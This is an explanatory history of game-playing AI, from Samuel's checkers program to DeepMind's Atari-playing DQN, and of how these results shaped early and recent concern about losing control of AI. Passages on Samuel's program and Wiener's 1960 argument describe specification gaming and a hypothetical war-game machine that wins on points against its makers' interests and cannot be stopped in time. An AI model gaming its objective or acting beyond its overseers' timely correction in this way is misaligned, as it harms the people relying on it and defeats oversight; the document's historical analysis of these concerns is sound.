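# Game-playing AI milestones and their role in concern about AI risk

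## What should a reader know first about games in AI research?

Since the 1950s, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have written programs that play board games, and later card games and video games. The early programs played at the level of weak amateurs. Over about sixty years, programs became superhuman at one game after another, meaning that they played better than the best humans. The term applies only to the particular game. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not have played checkers. When a program beat a champion, people drew conclusions about where AI was heading, and some thought the direction was dangerous.

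In the debate over game milestones, "AI risk" means loss of control. If people build systems more capable than themselves across most tasks that matter, they may no longer be able to correct those systems or switch them off. This worry is separate from job loss and from misuse, where a person deliberately does harm with an AI system that works as intended. Much of the debate concerns takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A takeoff might last decades and involve the whole economy, or it might happen very quickly inside a single project, a scenario called "foom".

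### Why researchers chose games

The mathematician Claude Shannon made the early case for studying chess in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). He conceded that a chess program was perhaps of no practical importance, but he hoped it would lead to progress on other problems, such as routing telephone calls, translating languages and making simple military decisions. Chess has exact rules and an exact goal, it is hard but not hopelessly so, and its separate squares and moves suit a digital computer. Shannon also saw a philosophical use for chess. Most people believed that playing it well required thinking, so a machine that played well would force them either to accept that machines could think or to narrow their definition of thinking.

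Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, preferred checkers because its simpler rules let him concentrate on learning. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) reported that a computer could learn to play a better game than the person who had programmed it. Nobody knew a procedure that guaranteed at least a draw at checkers, so there was something to learn, and the piece count roughly showed who was ahead. The rules were definite and known, which Samuel noted is not true of many economically important problems. He could use recorded master games as a standard for testing the program. Many people knew checkers, so they could follow what the program was doing, even if they did not believe that machines could learn.

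Games are also easy to repeat. A program that loses breaks nothing and can start again at once. Samuel's program needed 8 or 10 hours of machine time to play better than he did. In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, says that AlphaGo, the company's program for the board game Go, played hundreds of thousands of games against itself. A robot or a medical system could not fail that often without unacceptable harm or expense.

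Finally, popular games have human champions, so researchers can measure programs against a recognized top level of play. But when the checkers program Chinook qualified to play Marion Tinsley, who had dominated the game for forty years, the American and English federations refused to sanction the match because they did not want a computer playing for a human title (Schaeffer, Lake and colleagues, 1996, *CHINOOK*).

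### Game trees and evaluation functions

Tic-tac-toe is small enough to show how a program can choose a move. In this position it is X's turn:

```
 X | O | X
---+---+---
 O | O | X
---+---+---
   |   |
```

X has three moves. Bottom right completes the right-hand column and wins. Bottom middle blocks O's column. O must then take bottom right to stop X, X fills the last square, and the game is a draw. Bottom left lets O win at once by playing bottom middle. If a win for X counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, the moves are worth +1, 0 and −1, in that order.

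The branching diagram of all such continuations is the game tree. A program scores it from the end backward, taking the highest score among the branches when X is to move and the lowest when O is to move, assuming O will play as well as possible. After X's move to bottom middle, for instance, O could blunder into a loss (+1) or hold the draw (0), so the move is worth 0. Programmers call this procedure minimax. Two players can fill the board in at most 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 orders, so a computer can search the whole tree and never lose. MIT's *Status of AI Game Players* (2004), a page of course notes, ranks computers as tied with "every human over age 12" for best in the world at tic-tac-toe.

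A chess program cannot search every possible continuation. Shannon assumed about 30 legal moves at each turn and a game of 40 moves a side, which gives around 10^120 continuations from the starting position. A program therefore has to stop after a few moves and estimate who stands better, using an evaluation function that assigns a number to a position. Shannon's example gave 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It subtracted half a point for each badly placed pawn, added a tenth of a point for each available move, and gave the king 200 points so that losing it outweighed everything else. The score was White's total minus Black's. Such estimates can mislead, because a disaster may lie one move beyond where the search stopped.

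### Learning from play

Shannon chose his numbers by hand, but a program can find them by playing. This is an example of reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In tic-tac-toe, the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 for anything else.

Two further terms come up constantly. A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its next action. A value function is an estimate of how much reward, or what chance of winning, follows from a position. For tic-tac-toe the value function can be a plain table, since there are only 3^9 = 19,683 ways to mark nine squares with X, O or nothing, many of them impossible in play. A program playing X starts with 1 for every position in which X has three in a row, 0 for every lost or drawn position, and 0.5, a pure guess, for the rest. Its policy is to make the move that leads to the highest value,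 with an occasional random move so that it also tries positions it would otherwise never see. As it plays, it shifts the value of each position a little toward the value of the position that followed:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[V(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the earlier position, s′ the later one, and α a small number that sets the speed of learning. Suppose α is 0.1 and X completes the column in the position above. The value of the position before the move rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.55. After a second similar game it is 0.595. Over many games it approaches 1, and the values of the positions that lead to it begin to rise too, so the results of finished games improve the choice of much earlier moves. Go has about 10^170 positions by Hassabis's figure, too many for a table, so programs use a neural network instead. This is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and it can estimate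 the value of a position that did not come up in training.

The learner also needs an opponent. In self-play, it learns from games against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponents get stronger as it does and no human has to play.

People still have to supply the goal. Samuel's program adjusted most of its own evaluation function, but Samuel himself set one fixed term, which rewarded having more pieces than the opponent. He wrote that if he had reversed the sign of that term, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, and learning would only have made it better at giving pieces away.

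### Elo ratings

Researchers needed to know how much stronger one program was than another, and chess players already had a scale for that. The Elo rating, which bears the name of the physicist Arpad Elo, turns the difference between two players' ratings into a prediction. If one player leads by d points, then

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.5. For a 200-point lead, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, so the stronger player's expected score is 1/1.316, or about 0.76 points per game. For a 400-point lead, 10^(−1) is 0.1, so the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds in the stronger player's favour by ten.

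A chess rating measures a player's strength only relative to the pool of players in which it was earned. *The main tasks of a semiotics of artificial intelligence* compares the rating of Magnus Carlsen, world chess champion in 2019, with that of the program Stockfish 9: 2,845 against 3,438. Under the Elo formula, a player with that 593-point lead would be expected to score about 97 points in 100 games. But Carlsen earned his rating against people and Stockfish earned its rating against other programs, so this estimate is only rough.

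### The milestones

By the turn of the century, programs already played checkers, Othello and Scrabble better than the best humans, and backgammon and chess as well as the world champions, according to *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001). The table lists the results that matter most for the debate about risk.

| Year | System | Game | Result | Learned from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Samuel's program | Checkers | Learned to play better than its author, but not at expert level | Self-play, human opponents and recorded master games |
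| 1967 | Mac Hack | Chess | First program to beat a person in official tournament play | Nothing |
| From 1992 | TD-Gammon | Backgammon | Came close to the world's strongest players | Self-play |
| 1994 | Chinook | Checkers | Took the title when Tinsley, who was ill, withdrew after six draws | Nothing |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | Chess | Beat world champion Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ | Almost nothing |
| 2015 | DQN | 49 Atari video games | Reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score in 29 of them | Its own play, without an opponent |
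| 2016 | AlphaGo | Go | Beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 | Human games, then self-play |
| 2017 | Libratus | Two-player poker | Beat four professionals over 120,000 hands | Self-play |
| 2017 | AlphaGo Zero | Go | Beat the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee 100–0 | Self-play |
| 2017 | AlphaZero | Chess, shogi and Go | Beat the leading programs in all three | Self-play |
| 2019 | OpenAI Five | Dota 2 | Beat the reigning world champion team 2–0 | Self-play |
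| 2019 | AlphaStar | StarCraft II | Ranked above 99.8% of active human players | Human games, then self-play |

"Nothing" in the last column means that people wrote and tuned the evaluation function. Deep Blue is marked "almost" because its programmers also used a large collection of grandmaster games for its openings. Some of the programs in the table were not superhuman. Samuel's was far from it, and in a follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, he reported that his much improved program still could not outplay the masters. AlphaStar remained below the very best StarCraft players.

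### Chess as the fruit fly of AI

The historian Nathan Ensmenger disagrees with researchers' own accounts of why they chose games, which make the choice sound purely technical. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) takes its title from the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod, who called chess the drosophila of AI in 1965, when he had to justify spending expensive computer time on it. Geneticists worked out much of the theory of inheritance using drosophila, a fruit fly, so Kronrod presumably meant that a simple system can teach general lessons. But Ensmenger points out that the fruit fly suited some kinds of genetics better than others, and that fields such as embryology were neglected as a result.

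Other games also had clear rules and winners, but in Ensmenger's account chess prevailed largely because of the culture around it. Western intellectuals admired the game, and many of the mathematicians who built early computers played it. Players had already recorded a vast number of games in chess notation, which made them usable as data. Ratings and tournaments let researchers show steady progress in public, which was valuable in the 1970s, when the Lighthill Report, a critical British review, led to cuts in AI funding. The Computer History Museum adds that the founders of AI had inherited a philosophical tradition that identified intelligence with logic and gave little weight to its bodily, emotional and social forms, so chess looked to them like the highest form of intelligence.

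Researchers' wish to win tournaments then determined which methods survived. Shannon had described a brute-force approach, which searches every line to a fixed depth, and a selective one, which follows only promising lines, as strong human players do. He preferred selective search. But brute-force minimax was robust and easy to program, and it improved as computers got faster. After a minimax program won the first computer chess championships in the early 1970s, researchers almost completely gave up on selective search. Deep Blue, the culmination of the brute-force approach, examined 200 million positions a second. In its final form it played one six-game match, too few games for an Elo rating, before IBM took it apart. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, complained that the field had behaved like geneticists who spend their careers breeding flies to race, and had mainly produced "very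 fast fruit flies".

Ensmenger's argument is strong for chess between 1970 and 1997. It is weaker for games in general, because Samuel's program and TD-Gammon had already learned from play by methods that do not depend on any particular game. Ensmenger noted in 2011 that the best Go programs were no better than advanced amateurs, and that some researchers hoped Go, where brute-force search fails, would lead to more general techniques. To a fair extent, work on Go did lead to them. Hassabis traces AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves mathematical theorems, directly to the search and learning methods of AlphaZero. He has an obvious interest in claiming that connection, but AlphaProof does use those methods outside board games.

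Researchers tended to pick games in which programs could make visible progress. Over the same decades, as Ensmenger observes, work on natural language and deductive reasoning produced no comparable victories, so a list of games won, like the table above, overstates how fast AI as a whole was advancing.

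## What did early game programs have to do with the first warnings?

Arthur Samuel's checkers program was the main technical example in one of the first warnings about AI from a scientist. The warning came from Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. *TASRA* (2023), a survey of the ways AI could harm whole societies, names Wiener, Alan Turing and the British statistician I. J. Good among the first to raise the danger outside fiction. Good also knew Samuel's work but gave it much less weight.

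### How Samuel's program learned

To choose a move, the program looked at least three moves ahead, counting each side's turn as one, and went further when captures were pending. It scored the positions it reached using a weighted sum of terms, then worked back to the best move by minimax. Samuel fixed one term, the piece advantage, and supplied a list of 38 other possible terms, most of them simple comparisons between the two sides. The program used 16 of these at a time. It selected them itself and set the weight and sign of each.

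A game of checkers gives a learner very little information, because the result comes only once, after about 70 moves. Samuel found a way to get a signal from almost every move. A score is more reliable when it comes from looking ahead than when it comes from the current position alone, so at each turn the program compared the score it had given the position one turn earlier with the score it now got by looking ahead. He called the difference delta. If delta was positive, the earlier score had probably been too low, so the terms that had raised it deserved more weight and the terms that had lowered it deserved less.

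Suppose, to simplify, that the pieces are level and only two other terms are in use. The program's mobility is 3 better than its opponent's, and its control of the centre is 2 worse. With weights of 16 and 4, the position scores 16 × 3 − 4 × 2 = 40. One turn later, looking ahead gives 55, so delta is +15. The program does not change the weights directly. For each term it keeps a number C, between −1 and 1, which records how well the sign of that term has matched the sign of delta. It updates C first:

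C ← C + (±1 − C)/N

The sign is plus if the term and delta agree and minus if they disagree. N starts at 16 and grows with experience, so each move changes C less and less. Suppose N is 16, mobility has a C of 0.40 and agrees with delta, and the centre has a C of 0.20 and disagrees. Mobility's C rises to 0.40 + 0.60/16 = 0.4375, and the centre's falls to 0.20 − 1.20/16 = 0.125.

The term with the largest C gets the maximum weight, here 16. If the ratio between the two values of C is at least n but less than n + 1, the larger weight is 2^n times the smaller. The ratio has risen from 2 to 3.5, so the smaller weight falls from 4 to 2. With the new weights, the old position would score 48 − 4 = 44, a little closer to the look-ahead score of 55.

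Samuel noted a flaw in this method in a footnote. The program learns to make its scores agree with its later scores, so it could get perfect agreement by counting the squares on the board, a number that never changes, and learn nothing about checkers. The fixed piece-advantage term prevented this. Researchers now call this kind of failure specification gaming.

The program practiced by playing both sides, called Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights as it played, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game and took over Alpha's if Alpha won. In the first series of 28 games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12, and its learning was erratic. At least 20 different terms held the top weight at some point, and bad play by the opponent often misled it. Some fairly good amateurs who tried it partway through called it "tricky but beatable". Samuel then made the program revise its weights more cautiously.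 In the first 28 games of the next series, Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6, though he warned that the two results were not strictly comparable.

### Wiener's argument

Wiener gave his warning in a lecture in December 1959, five months after Samuel's paper came out, and published it in *Science* the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He had worried about learning machines since at least 1949, when he warned, in a passage that Vice quotes, that the more independence people gave such machines, the more the machines might defy their wishes. That earlier warning was speculation, but by 1959 he could cite a working program.

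Wiener argued that checkers programs had escaped the "completely effective control" of their makers. He wrote that they could already beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training (Samuel's own figure was 8 or 10), and that their opponents reported originality in their tactics and even in the way they weighted their strategy. He was responding to the common claim that nothing could come out of a machine that had not gone into it, which many took to mean that a machine must always stay under its maker's control.

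The designer of such a program also loses an effective understanding of how it reaches its decisions. Wiener accepted that people might always be able to work this out in principle, but they might not do so until long after the machine had finished its task, when their criticism would be too late.

Wiener thought this delay was central to the danger. The ability to stop a machine helps only if someone knows in time that it needs stopping. He compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient cannot stand, even if the muscles work well, because they give no information about the body's position. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Its owner might go bankrupt, with a huge stock of bottles he could not sell, before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

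Wiener then turned to nuclear war. He thought people might well use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody could train such a machine on real wars, since enough wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity, so it would have to learn from a war game, as officers do. But if the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart", including national survival. Wiener concluded that before people start a machine they cannot interrupt in time, they need to be sure they have given it the purpose they want.

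The war-game example is the strongest part of Wiener's argument, because it doesn't depend on the machine being smarter than people or having wishes of its own. His comparison of machines to slaves is less convincing. He claimed that nothing can be both completely intelligent and completely obedient, but his only evidence was that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman masters.

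### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered in *Science* that September, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints the central passage. He wrote that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and has no will, and that apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that has not gone in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from these by rules the programmer laid down. Anyone who thinks otherwise, he argued, must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

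The dispute reached the newspapers. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a page from 1960 with a headline about IBM experts who saw no threat of electronic brains taking over. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for social scientists, wrote that AI was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". His employer, IBM, had a commercial interest in the subject. According to an excerpt from Jonathan Schaeffer's history of computer checkers in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, IBM's president arranged to show Samuel's program to shareholders and correctly predicted that the share price would rise by fifteen points.

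Samuel was right that his program had no will, and Wiener had invited that reply by talking of defiance in 1949. But Wiener's 1960 argument does not depend on a machine having a will, since the bottle factory in his example has none either.

Samuel and Wiener were making different claims about whether a machine can produce anything new. Samuel meant that every step follows from the instructions, while Wiener meant that people cannot foresee where the instructions will lead. In *God and Golem, Inc*, which he finished in 1963, Wiener accepted that in one sense the designer had built in all of the program's intelligence. But if Samuel had foreseen all of its habits, he should have had no trouble beating it, and for a considerable period it beat him rather consistently. Samuel was not a checkers expert, and he overtook the program again after some further instruction and practice. Wiener still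 has the better argument on this point. Samuel partly concedes it when he refers to "subsidiary intentions", because a programmer may never have thought of the intentions that follow from his rules.

Samuel has the better case on control, at least for his own program, which he could still control even though it had beaten him. It usually took about 30 seconds per move, slow enough for people to follow. It was also fairly easy to inspect, because its strategy depended on the piece advantage and 16 weighted terms, and it frequently printed the leading terms. Samuel could also return it by hand to an earlier state.

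Samuel's paper, though, supports Wiener on the question of purpose. A program that learned give-away checkers because of a reversed sign would have followed Samuel's instructions exactly and defeated his intention. This mistake would be obvious within a game or two of checkers, but Wiener argued that it might not be in a war, and Samuel doesn't answer that argument in the passage from his reply.

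Wiener also overrated the program. He thought that with a little more work on the endgame it might begin to approach master level. In 1962 it had beaten Robert Nealey, whom IBM described as one of the country's foremost players, and many people took the news to mean that computers would soon be smarter than humans. Schaeffer shows that the game proved little. Nealey had not yet won a state championship. On his sixteenth move he moved the last piece guarding his back row, which gave the program a free king and turned a draw into a loss. The program later blundered too, but Nealey missed the draw. He won a rematch with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two players in the world championship match and lost all eight.

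Magazines still raised the question of machines taking over. When *U.S. News & World Report* asked Wiener about it in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he said there was definitely a danger if people did not take a realistic attitude, and he blamed intellectual laziness. In *Will the Computer Outwit Man*, a feature for *Fortune*, Burck (1964) explained that people often recognize patterns by rules they cannot state, which was an obstacle because researchers had to state those rules before a machine could follow them.

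Samuel had not changed his mind by 1981, when he commented on one of Wiener's earlier papers. He accused Wiener in his later years of "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and judged his fears largely unjustified (Samuel, 1981). Nothing like Wiener's catastrophe had happened by then, but Wiener was warning about machines that people trust with decisions as important as war, and the computers of 1981 were a poor test of that. In the same comments, Samuel endorsed something Wiener had written around 1952, that the danger in machines lies in "our own stupidities and shortcomings" and not in any independent will. This is close to Wiener's 1960 argument, since a machine that faithfully pursues a badly stated goal carries out its maker's mistake.

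### What Good took from game programs

Good, who had worked with Turing as a codebreaker during the war, briefly discussed game programs in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* in 1962. He recalled the cliché that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to do, except when it goes wrong. He wrote that it had been useful for explaining early computers to newcomers but was becoming less so now that programs could play checkers and prove elementary theorems, sometimes with better proofs than their programmers would have thought of. In a note he added that people tend to say a machine has made a judgment when its designers do not fully understand the logic of its decision. He expected learning by reinforcement to produce such judgments. This resembles Wiener's second step, but Good did not sound alarmed.

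Good thought the main problem was giving a machine as much potential for intelligence as a small lizard has, rather than getting it to play checkers, even though a lizard is "totally unable to play draughts". Evolution had taken billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years to develop the human form. So once engineers had matched the lizard's potential, they could probably match the baby's by spending many times more money, and a baby Newton's for a small percentage more. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected an "explosive development in science" to follow, and guessed that it would happen in 1978.

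The argument that made I. J. Good famous appears in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better ones, which could design better ones still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

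No step of Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on games, and the argument would have been much the same if Samuel had never written his checkers program. A program that plays superhuman checkers cannot design a computer, and Good never suggested that it could. For him, game programs had only weakened the objection that a machine can never do more than its programmer has thought of.

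### Deep Blue

By Wiener's reasoning, Deep Blue should have been less worrying than Samuel's program, because it did not learn from its games. It ran brute-force search on very fast hardware that included 480 special-purpose chess chips. It usually looked about six moves ahead for each player, and much further along forcing lines. Its evaluation function had roughly 8,000 features. Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, who built the machine and described it in *Deep Blue* (2002), set most of the weights by hand. Grandmasters advised the team, which could adjust the program between games, so in effect the people learned from the games and the program did not.

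Garry Kasparov won the first game of his May 1997 match against IBM's Deep Blue and lost the second. Three draws followed, and he resigned the sixth game after 19 moves. The second game had shaken him. Deep Blue passed up a chance to win material and strengthened its position instead, as a strong human player might. Kasparov suggested that a person had intervened, which IBM denied.

Writing from the time only partly supports the common explanation that Deep Blue's victory raised little concern about AI risk because the machine could not learn. The match alarmed some writers. *Newsweek* put Kasparov on its cover under the headline *The Brain's Last Stand*, and the columnist Charles Krauthammer titled his *Weekly Standard* essay on the match *Be Afraid*. Krauthammer was alarmed by how well the machine had played in the second game, not by any ability to learn.

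IBM played down Deep Blue by telling visitors to its match website that the machine was not a learning system. But researchers who dismissed the result tended to give a different reason. After Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov in 1996, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told *The New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realized that it did not. John McCarthy's complaint about racing fruit flies was about wasted science, not danger. Both men focused on the fact that brute force had been enough to win.

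These reasons are hard to separate. Chess experts had supplied nearly all of Deep Blue's knowledge, so it had no way to become good at anything else, and a program that learned might have looked less limited. Still, very little of this reaction, fearful or dismissive, was about losing control of machines in Wiener's sense. Whether a program could learn does not seem to have decided how the public reacted. Samuel's program did learn, but in 1962 people were stirred up simply by the news that a computer had beaten a supposed champion.

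## How did one program learn dozens of Atari games?

Samuel's method of learning from the difference between one score and the next had its first big success in backgammon. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, wrote TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned by playing against itself and came close to the best human players. Twenty years later DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, built on TD-Gammon to create the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play Atari games from the picture on the screen.

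### TD-Gammon

Brute-force search works badly in backgammon because of the dice. In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, Tesauro (1995) counted 21 possible rolls per turn and about 20 legal moves for each, or several hundred branches at every step, compared with 30 to 40 in chess. A backgammon program therefore depends on a good evaluation function. Tesauro's previous program, Neurogammon, learned one from recorded expert games, while TD-Gammon learned its own from self-play.

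"TD" stands for temporal difference. At each step the network estimates the expected result of the game. The temporal-difference error is the change from one estimate to the next:

δ = Y(t+1) − Y(t)

This works like Samuel's delta, except that TD-Gammon also corrects its estimates from earlier in the game, the older ones less. It changes each weight w in the network by

α × δ × (g(t) + λg(t−1) + λ²g(t−2) + …)

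Here g(t) is the rate at which the estimate for position t would rise if w rose slightly, α is again the speed of learning, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the correction fades for older positions. Suppose the network gives White a 0.60 chance of winning, and 0.70 one move later, so δ is 0.10. Let α be 0.1 and λ be 0.7. If g is 0.5 for the position that scored 0.60 and 0.2 for the only position before it, the weight rises by 0.1 × 0.10 × (0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.0064, which raises both estimates a little.

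At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate. If White wins after a last estimate of 0.9, the error is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Using the actual result removes the flaw Samuel had noted in his own method, because a network that gave every position the same score would have errors when games ended.

TD-Gammon began with random weights, so its first games sometimes took thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in human games. Within a few thousand games it had learned to hit exposed enemy pieces and to protect its own. After 200,000 games, a version that received only the raw position played about as well as Neurogammon. Tesauro then made TD-Gammon better than any earlier program by adding some human knowledge of backgammon, in the form of features he had designed by hand for Neurogammon.

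Against leading players, TD-Gammon lost by 13 points over 51 games in 1991 and by 7 points over 38 games in 1992. A later version lost by one point over 40 games to Bill Robertie, a former world champion. TD-Gammon also changed how experts played. For thirty years, nearly all of them had played certain opening rolls with a bold move called slotting. TD-Gammon rated a different move higher, and after a few top players tried it with success, slotting almost disappeared from tournaments.

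Other researchers had less success when they tried the same method on chess, Go and checkers. According to Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, many concluded that TD-Gammon was a special case. Tesauro had explained that the dice helped by forcing the program into varied positions, whereas self-play in a game without chance can settle into a narrow set of positions and a bad strategy that happens to work there. Researchers had also shown that a neural network trained by this kind of method could diverge, with its estimates drifting further and further from the truth, so most of them worked with simpler evaluation functions.

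### From pixels to action values

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues first tried DQN on seven games for the Atari 2600, a home console. In February 2015, their *Nature* paper *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* extended the method to 49 games.

The Atari screen shows 60 colour pictures a second, each 210 by 160 pixels. DQN converts them to grey, shrinks them to 84 by 84 and combines the last four, because a single picture does not show which way a ball is moving. It also receives the changes in score, the number of lives left and the number of actions available. Nobody tells it what the actions do or what the objects on the screen are. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, describes learning to choose actions directly from pixels as a major achievement. Earlier Atari programs had relied on hand-designed features.

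TD-Gammon had the rules of backgammon built in, so it could score the position after each legal move and pick the best. DQN has no model of what will happen when it pushes the joystick left, so its network estimates the value of each action directly. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected total future reward from taking action a in situation s and playing as well as possible afterwards. The network outputs one value for each available action, and a game has between 4 and 18 actions. DQN takes the action with the highest value except when it acts at random. The share of random actions falls from 100% at the start of training to 10% over the first million frames.

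After each action, DQN has a slightly better basis for judging it. The network's target for the action is

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action there. The discount factor γ, which DeepMind set at 0.99, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the network valued a move in Breakout, a game of knocking bricks out of a wall with a ball, at 5.5. The ball breaks a brick, for a reward of 1, and the best action in the new situation has a value of 5. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95, so the estimate was 0.45 too low, and training adjusts the weights to bring it closer. This is again a temporal-difference error, now with a reward included.

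DQN gives very little weight to distant rewards because it discounts them at every decision, and it makes about 15 decisions a second, one for every fourth frame. A reward seven seconds away counts for about 35% of its value, and a reward a minute away for about 0.01%.

Two additions kept the network from diverging. The first was experience replay. DQN stores its latest million experiences, each consisting of a situation, an action, a reward and the next situation, and trains on random batches of 32. Training in order would mean training on long runs of almost identical pictures. DQN's current behavior would also determine its training data. Once it rated moving left as best, nearly all its examples would come from the left of the screen, and it could get stuck there. Replay mixes old and new experiences and lets DQN use each one many times. Kumaran and Hassabis of DeepMind reported in *From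 Pixels to Actions* (2015) that performance deteriorated severely without it.

The second addition, the target network, came with the 2015 version. The target depends on the network's own estimates, so when training raises the estimated value of one situation, it often raises the value of the next one too, which raises the target. This feedback can keep pushing the estimates up. To prevent this, DQN computes its targets with an older copy of the network and replaces that copy only at intervals.

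DeepMind changed the goal in one way during training. Because some games award single points and others thousands, it counted every gain in score as +1 and every loss as −1. This let the team use the same learning rate for all the games, but DQN could not tell a large gain from a small one. It therefore learned to score often, which in most games is a good way to score highly.

### The results and the human baseline

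The 2013 paper gave scores for random play, for DQN and for an expert human player. The last column here applies the formula that DeepMind used in 2015, in which random play is 0% and the human score is 100%:

100 × (DQN score − random score)/(human score − random score)

| Game | Random | DQN | Human | DQN relative to human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
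| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| Q*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

The paper described DQN as close to human performance on Beam Rider, which is generous because DQN reached only 53% of the human score. Mnih and colleagues thought the last three games were harder because they require longer-term strategies.

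By 2015, DQN had outperformed the best earlier learning methods on 43 of the 49 games and reached more than 75% of the human score on 29. That was the paper's threshold for human-level play, so the 29 include some games in which DQN did not beat the human. Its best results came in Video Pinball, Boxing and Breakout. In Breakout, it learned to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall and send the ball through to the back, where it destroyed many bricks as it bounced around.

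DQN did worst in Montezuma's Revenge, in which an explorer has to climb ladders, avoid enemies and fetch keys to open doors. In such games a player may need hundreds of actions to earn the first point. DQN explores by acting at random, and random actions almost never produce the right sequence. As a rough illustration, if a player had to make 30 correct choices in a row, with a one-in-three chance of getting each right, random play would succeed about once in 200 trillion attempts. Until DQN scores, its targets contain no reward to learn from. In *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, Hosu and Rebedea (2016) got around the problem by starting the learner at points that human players had already reached, and its results improved substantially.

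The human baseline for the 49 games came from one professional games tester, who practiced each game for about two hours, then played about 20 rounds of at most five minutes each, without sound and without being able to pause or save. This is a fair measure of what a competent player can do soon after picking up a game, but it is a poor guide to longer games or to the best human play, since people who have spent years on one game can score far higher.

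DQN trained for about 38 days of playing time on each game, more than 400 times as long as the human tester practiced, so the comparison doesn't show that it learned as quickly as a person. But the tester had the advantage of prior knowledge. Kumaran and Hassabis pointed out that people already know how a ball bounces off a wall.

### One procedure, many networks

DQN's results were evidence about how it might do at games it had not yet tried, whereas a stronger Deep Blue would have shown nothing new about its prospects at checkers. DeepMind chose settings such as the learning rate through informal trials on five games, then used them unchanged on the other 44, which included boxing, shooting and car racing. Commercial designers had made the games to entertain people, so researchers could not have shaped them, even unconsciously, to suit the method. Kumaran and Hassabis called DQN a "general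 purpose learning agent".

The learning procedure was general, but Mnih and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, starting from scratch every time. A network's weights encode the value of particular pixel patterns in one game, and a white square near the bottom of the screen may be a ball in one game and a bullet in another. The same output may also stand for different actions. Training a Breakout network further on Pong would have changed the weights it used for Breakout, and the procedure had no way to protect what the network had already learned. The result was 49 separate systems, most of them good at one game and useless at the rest.

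Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, drew this distinction in March 2016 in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, writing that the field had mostly demonstrated "general approaches for building narrow systems". He thought this did not imply much progress toward general systems, which would need to transfer what they learned from one task to another. This seems the right way to read DQN, which was strong evidence that one method could replace a lot of specialized programming but weak evidence about how soon a single system would do many things.

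### What Russell and Brundage made of it

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook, was among the best-known researchers worried about AI. In the Quanta Magazine interview *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he said of the Atari result, "If your newborn baby did that you would think it was possessed." The magazine reported that the network had learned in a matter of hours. However long the training took, it included 38 days' worth of play, which is a lot of practice compared with a newborn's.

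Russell was impressed that DQN started with so little, but he said there were some games where it "just doesn't get it". A person in front of a locked door thinks of unlocking it, remembers that this takes a key, and goes to fetch one. DQN has only basic joystick movements, and Russell argued that it could never make progress on such a task without some representation of "unlock the door". He counted this among two or three unsolved problems, and it was not clear to him that any major obstacle to human-level AI would remain if researchers solved them all.

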